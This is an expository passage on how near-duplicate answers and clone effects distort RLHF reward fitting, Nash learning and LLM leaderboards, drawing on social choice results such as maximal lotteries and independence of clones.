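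A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that the same failure can occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks that have one hidden layer and bounded parameters. The misranked answers are again near-copies of each other. The counterexamples need more answers as the model becomes more flexible, with d(d + 1) + 2 needed for polynomials of degree d. These results show that a fixed architecture can't guarantee unanimity on every dataset, but not how often a large reward model would make this mistake on real data.

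The same paper shows that better data can help. Under suitable assumptions, linear models respect unanimity if the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and are all the same distance apart. Even with such data, the model may fail to follow a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. A typical RLHF dataset is far from meeting these conditions, since some answers are near-copies and others have little in common.

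Ge and colleagues replace loss minimisation with a rule restricted to rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the answers that can come first, the rule puts the one with the most head-to-head wins in first place, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. It satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, but it still depends on counts of head-to-head wins, which extra copies change. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for linear rewards. On synthetic and real data, this algorithm produces fewer violations of both properties than linear Bradley–Terry fitting.

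### Replacing scores with a lottery

Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey describes no composition-consistent method for learning reward scores. One theoretical obstacle is that scores produce a ranking, and no ranking rule that treats voters equally can be composition-consistent in every election. The closest existing approach doesn't assign scores to answers.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. The margin between two answers is the number of annotators who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, and the expectation is over drawing one answer from each distribution. A maximal lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games. If one answer beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

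In the illustration, a beats b by 4 votes, b beats c by 6 and c beats a by 2. The maximal lottery assigns probability 1/2 to a, 1/6 to b and 1/3 to c. Adding an equally liked copy of c leaves a at 1/2 and b at 1/6, while c and its copy share the remaining 1/3.

The maximal lottery can also favor the better of two clones. The three rankings in the illustration are the shorter ballots from the 12-voter election, in which a replaces the clones a1 and a2. On the full ballots, the lottery assigns a's entire probability of 1/2 to a2, which voters prefer to a1 by 9 to 3.

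Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that maximal lotteries are the only rule satisfying both composition consistency and population consistency. Population consistency requires that if two separate groups of voters would both choose the same lottery, the combined group can choose it too. In RLHF, this would apply when a developer merges the data from two groups of annotators.

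The theorem has further conditions, which Brandl and colleagues include in their definition of a rule:

- The rule depends only on the share of voters with each ranking, so it treats voters equally and ignores the size of the electorate.
- If two lotteries are acceptable, so is any mixture of them.
- The result varies continuously with the votes, in a technical sense that still allows jumps at ties.
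- With two options and unanimous voters, the rule chooses the option they prefer.
- Elections with more than one acceptable lottery are rare exceptions.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* proves a version for ordinary electorates with a finite number of voters, under a weaker continuity condition. It also shows that the set of possible options must be infinite, although each election has only finitely many. If that set is finite but has at least five options, some other rules satisfy both consistency conditions. Composition consistency alone doesn't single out maximal lotteries. For example, cubing every majority margin before computing the lottery gives a different rule that is composition-consistent but not population-consistent. Without lotteries, no rule of this kind can satisfy both conditions, even if independence of clones replaces composition consistency.

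### From maximal lotteries to training

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) brings this idea to language models. It uses a preference model to predict the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to a prompt over another. The language model's answers then compete with an opponent's, and training makes it more likely to produce answers that win more than half the time. The aim is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, this policy is a maximal lottery over all possible answers up to a given length.

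In this ideal form, Nash learning largely meets Berker and colleagues' call for composition-consistent RLHF. Unlike their own repair, it doesn't need complete rankings, because a maximal lottery depends only on the majority margin for each pair, which developers can estimate from ordinary comparisons. One careless ranking among thousands hardly changes these margins.

Another argument for maximal lotteries is a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, which Halpern and colleagues report. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and each contributes a single comparison, no method has an appreciably better worst-case guarantee on average welfare than a maximal lottery. An argument against maximal lotteries is that they don't divide probability between groups. If 60% of annotators always prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the blunt answer has probability 1. Choosing one annotator at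 random and following their preference would instead give the answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. This method is independent of clones but not composition-consistent.

Maximal lotteries are also not robust to approximate clones, however close the copies are. Suppose one answer beats all others, and someone adds a near-copy that 50.1% of annotators prefer to the original. If the near-copy beats everything else too, it gets all the probability. This is harmless if the original and the copy are interchangeable. But suppose two unrelated answers, x and y, are tied, so that any mixture of them is maximal. If someone adds a near-copy of y that beats both by 50.1% to 49.9%, it gets all the probability, and the probability of x can drop from one half to zero.

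In practice, Nash learning includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the resulting target as a quantal response equilibrium, in which better answers are more likely but worse ones keep some probability. The probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(w/τ), where w is its win rate against the trained policy and τ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty smooths out the sudden jumps, but it makes the number of copies matter again.

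Suppose 60% of annotators prefer x to y, the original model gives every answer on the list the same probability, and τ = 0.1. The maximal lottery would always choose x. With the penalty, x has probability 73%. If y appears on the list in two equally liked versions, x drops to 58%, and with three versions it drops to 48%, so the less popular answer appears more than half the time. If the versions of y instead divide its original probability between them, x stays at 73%. The result therefore depends on the total probability the original model gives to all phrasings of an answer, which no annotator has voted on.

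## Experiments and data: how much do near-duplicates change results?

The theorems show that a copied answer can change which answer scores highest, but they don't show how often this happens. Procaccia and colleagues tested standard fitting and their weighted method on a single question, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotators.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
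|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

The researchers built a dataset of 1,000 comparisons. For each one, they drew two topics at random, sometimes the same one twice, and had the model write a short description of Paris focused on each. They then drew an annotator type and asked the model to choose between the descriptions as that type of annotator would. A second dataset of the same size added a fourth topic, "restaurants", and left the annotators' tastes unchanged. The restaurant descriptions served as approximate clones of the food descriptions.

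Standard fitting gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted method, the average scores for the three topics hardly changed between the two datasets.

Average win rates explain the switch. If the simulated annotators follow their tastes exactly, romance beats art by 70 to 30, art beats food by 70 to 30, and food beats romance by 60 to 40. The average win rates are then 53% for romance, 50% for art and 47% for food. Adding restaurants raises the share of food-like answers from a third to half. Art's average then rises to 55% because it beats food, while romance's falls to 50% because it loses to food.

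The tastes form the same cycle that Procaccia and colleagues use in their proof, so the direction of the change is expected. But the experiment didn't meet the proof's assumptions, because each answer appeared in only one comparison and a small neural network computed the scores from text embeddings. The effect still appeared in results averaged over 20 runs.

The researchers first used a unit cube as the weighted method's answer space. They then tried a narrower space, in which every coordinate had to be within a factor of two of the same coordinate in some actual answer. Romance again came first on both datasets.

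The experiment used only one prompt, with simulated annotators and clones that the researchers added on purpose. The clones weren't paraphrases, so the experiment tests a change in the mix of topics. It covers only the reward model, not how a language model trained on these scores would describe Paris. Procaccia and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't show how common clones are in practice, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not divide so sharply by topic.

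### Choosing from more than two answers

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had already described a more severe failure when annotators pick a favourite from a longer list. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of picking an answer is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. Adding a third answer therefore never changes the ratio between the chances of the first two. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

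Near-copies violate the model's assumption that the odds between two answers don't depend on what else is in the list. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and a list contains two answers of the first kind and one of the second. If the 60% split evenly, the three answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. The fitted scores then put the minority's answer ahead by the logarithm of 40/30, about 0.29. With one answer of each kind, the majority's answer would lead by 0.41. The same vote-splitting hurt the two Republicans in Oregon.

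Xu and colleagues prove a general version for a population with two types of annotator, where each type prefers one kind of answer and is indifferent between answers of that kind. As the dataset grows, the trained model ends up producing only the minority's kind of answer if the majority's share of the population is smaller than the average share of its preferred answers in lists that contain both kinds. In mixed pairs, that average is always one half, so a majority can't lose. But if 80% of the sampled answers are of the majority's kind, they make up 66% of mixed lists of four on average, which is enough for a 60% majority to lose. A starting model that already favours what most people want can therefore cause the failure. The proof also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Simulations with a 60% majority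 and very simple models gave the same result.

The paper's language-model experiment used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more the other 70%. Xu and colleagues used 800 choices to train reward models based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

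When each choice was between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each got about 23%, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts.

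Some training methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences, uses the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward. Suppose there are two kinds of answer and 60% of people prefer the first. Training should then make each answer of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each answer of the second. With ten possible answers of each kind, the model gives the first kind 60% of the time, as intended. With ten of the first kind and 100 of the second, it gives the first kind only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour longer answers, because there are more ways to phrase them.

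Xu and colleagues blame the failure on the IIA assumption. In a footnote, Berker and colleagues point out that a rule independent of clones would also have prevented it. Annotators who want detail rank all three GPT-4 answers above the short one, and those who want brevity rank all three below it, so the three form a clone set. If we remove two of them, the remaining one beats the short answer 70 to 30. A clone-independent rule must therefore also choose one of the three from the full list.

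This is right, but such a rule would need more information than each annotator's favourite. Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairwise ones, but this doesn't help if the pairs only compare the chosen answer with the rest. Of the 100 annotators, the 30 who chose the short answer would each give it three wins over GPT-4 answers, for a total of 90, while the other 70 would each give it only one loss. Complete rankings would solve the problem, because they would record that 70 of the 100 annotators prefer each GPT-4 answer to the short one.

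Berker and colleagues call the result especially concerning because standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count. But choosing favourites from a list resembles plurality voting, where clones take votes from each other, and Xu and colleagues found no failure for reward fitting or DPO in the standard pairwise format. If there are only two kinds of answer and annotators are indifferent within each kind, the Borda count ranks the majority's preferred kind first however many copies there are, and the reversal in the Paris experiment required a third topic.

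### When a few voters separate the clones

Real rankings often contain pairs that are almost clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close a pair is by α, the share of voters who rank someone else between the two candidates, and β, the average number of candidates ranked between them. A pair can have a small α but a large β. If nine voters in ten rank the two next to each other and the tenth puts 98 candidates between them, α is 0.1 and β is 9.8.

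Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can extend independence of clones to approximate clones, however small α or β is. The proof uses 1,001 voters, of whom 500 rank the candidates abc, 500 cba and one acb. Everyone ranks b and c together, and all but one voter rank a and b together. If a wins, b should win after a withdraws, but c beats b by 501 to 500. If b or c wins, the other should win after the winner withdraws, but a beats either of them by 501 to 500.

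A weaker requirement is that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing whether one of the pair wins or which other candidates win. With four or more candidates, STV, Ranked Pairs and Schulze fail even this for any α above zero. With three candidates, STV meets it up to α = 1/3, and Ranked Pairs and Schulze always meet it. The three-candidate results hold only when the rule picks a single winner, and Delemazure thanks Berker for the counterexample showing this. Ranked Pairs and Schulze also meet the weaker requirement whenever one candidate beats every other head to head, as usually happens in large elections.

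As an alternative, Delemazure suggests randomised rules whose probabilities change only slightly when α is small. Maximal lotteries don't have this property, since their probabilities can change sharply when someone adds a near-clone. Electing the first choice of a randomly chosen voter does, because removing a candidate affects only the voters who ranked that candidate first, and nearly all of them rank the near-clone second.

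### How often removing a near-clone changes the result

The most relevant of Delemazure's three datasets comes from experiments in which people deliberated with the help of an AI system. In each of its 2,581 elections, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions. At least two of the statements were exact clones in 36.5% of these elections, compared with 17.3% when Delemazure generated the rankings at random.

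Small panels produce many clones by chance. A voter who ranks four statements at random places any given pair next to each other half the time, so exactly one of five voters will separate a pair in about 16% of cases. In the data, this happened for about 18% of pairs, barely above chance. Exact clones, which no voter separates, exceeded chance by more, at 8% of pairs against an expected 3%.

None of the 1,070 local elections in Scotland had exact clones, even when counting only voters who ranked every candidate. Near-clones did occur, and almost all of the closest pairs belonged to the same party. The third dataset, from figure skating, had exact clones in 22 of 48 competitions, but the competitions had only seven to nine judges, who largely agreed.

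The table shows the share of pairs for which each rule met the requirement when one of the two candidates was removed. Two candidates count as near-clones here if at most a fifth of voters separate them.

| Rule | AI-written statements: exact clones | AI-written statements: near-clones | Scottish elections: near-clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| STV | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
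| Borda | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |

The rules that are independent of exact clones therefore kept much of their advantage with near-clones, despite the negative theorems. For the AI-written statements, removing a near-clone broke the requirement for 15% of pairs under STV and 29% under Borda, the rule closest to standard reward fitting. These rates are partly due to how easily a five-person vote changes. Across all pairs of statements, similar or not, the failure rates were 38% for STV and 46% for Borda. The gap between the rules is better evidence than either rate, and neither rate applies to a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons.

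Of all the data in these studies, these statements are the closest to ordinary RLHF data. None of the studies counts the near-duplicates in a preference dataset used to train a released model.

### Duplicates on leaderboards

Public leaderboards can contain duplicate tasks as well as duplicate models. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of duplicate tasks on a ranking of 17 models, using a benchmark of 500 prompts with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first among the models. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. By the time they had added 250, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, which reflects a model's average performance.

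Their alternative treats evaluation as a three-player game. One player chooses prompts that separate the models, and the other two choose models to compete on them. Each model's rating depends on how well it does at an equilibrium of this game, where copies of a prompt share weight instead of each adding more. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even with 500 added copies. The guarantee doesn't cover near-copies, but these changed the rankings only gradually in the researchers' tests.

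In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues repeatedly added new models chosen for their high Elo ratings. The models increasingly specialised in whichever skills the initial prompts over-represented. Duplicated prompts could therefore affect which abilities developers work on, as well as leaderboard order.

Independence of clones wouldn't prevent this. If the models are the candidates, the prompts are the voters, and a voting rule is supposed to respond when 250 voters are added. Liu and colleagues make this point about social choice theory in general. It also applies to Berker and colleagues' suggestion of choosing among models with benchmarks as the voters. Near-copies of a benchmark could still change that choice under a composition-consistent rule, which only protects against near-copies of a model.

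Liu and colleagues duplicated only the prompts, so their experiment shows little about the effect of developers entering several versions of one model. They also warn that the judge may have favoured its own answers, so the ranking isn't an objective comparison of the 17 models.
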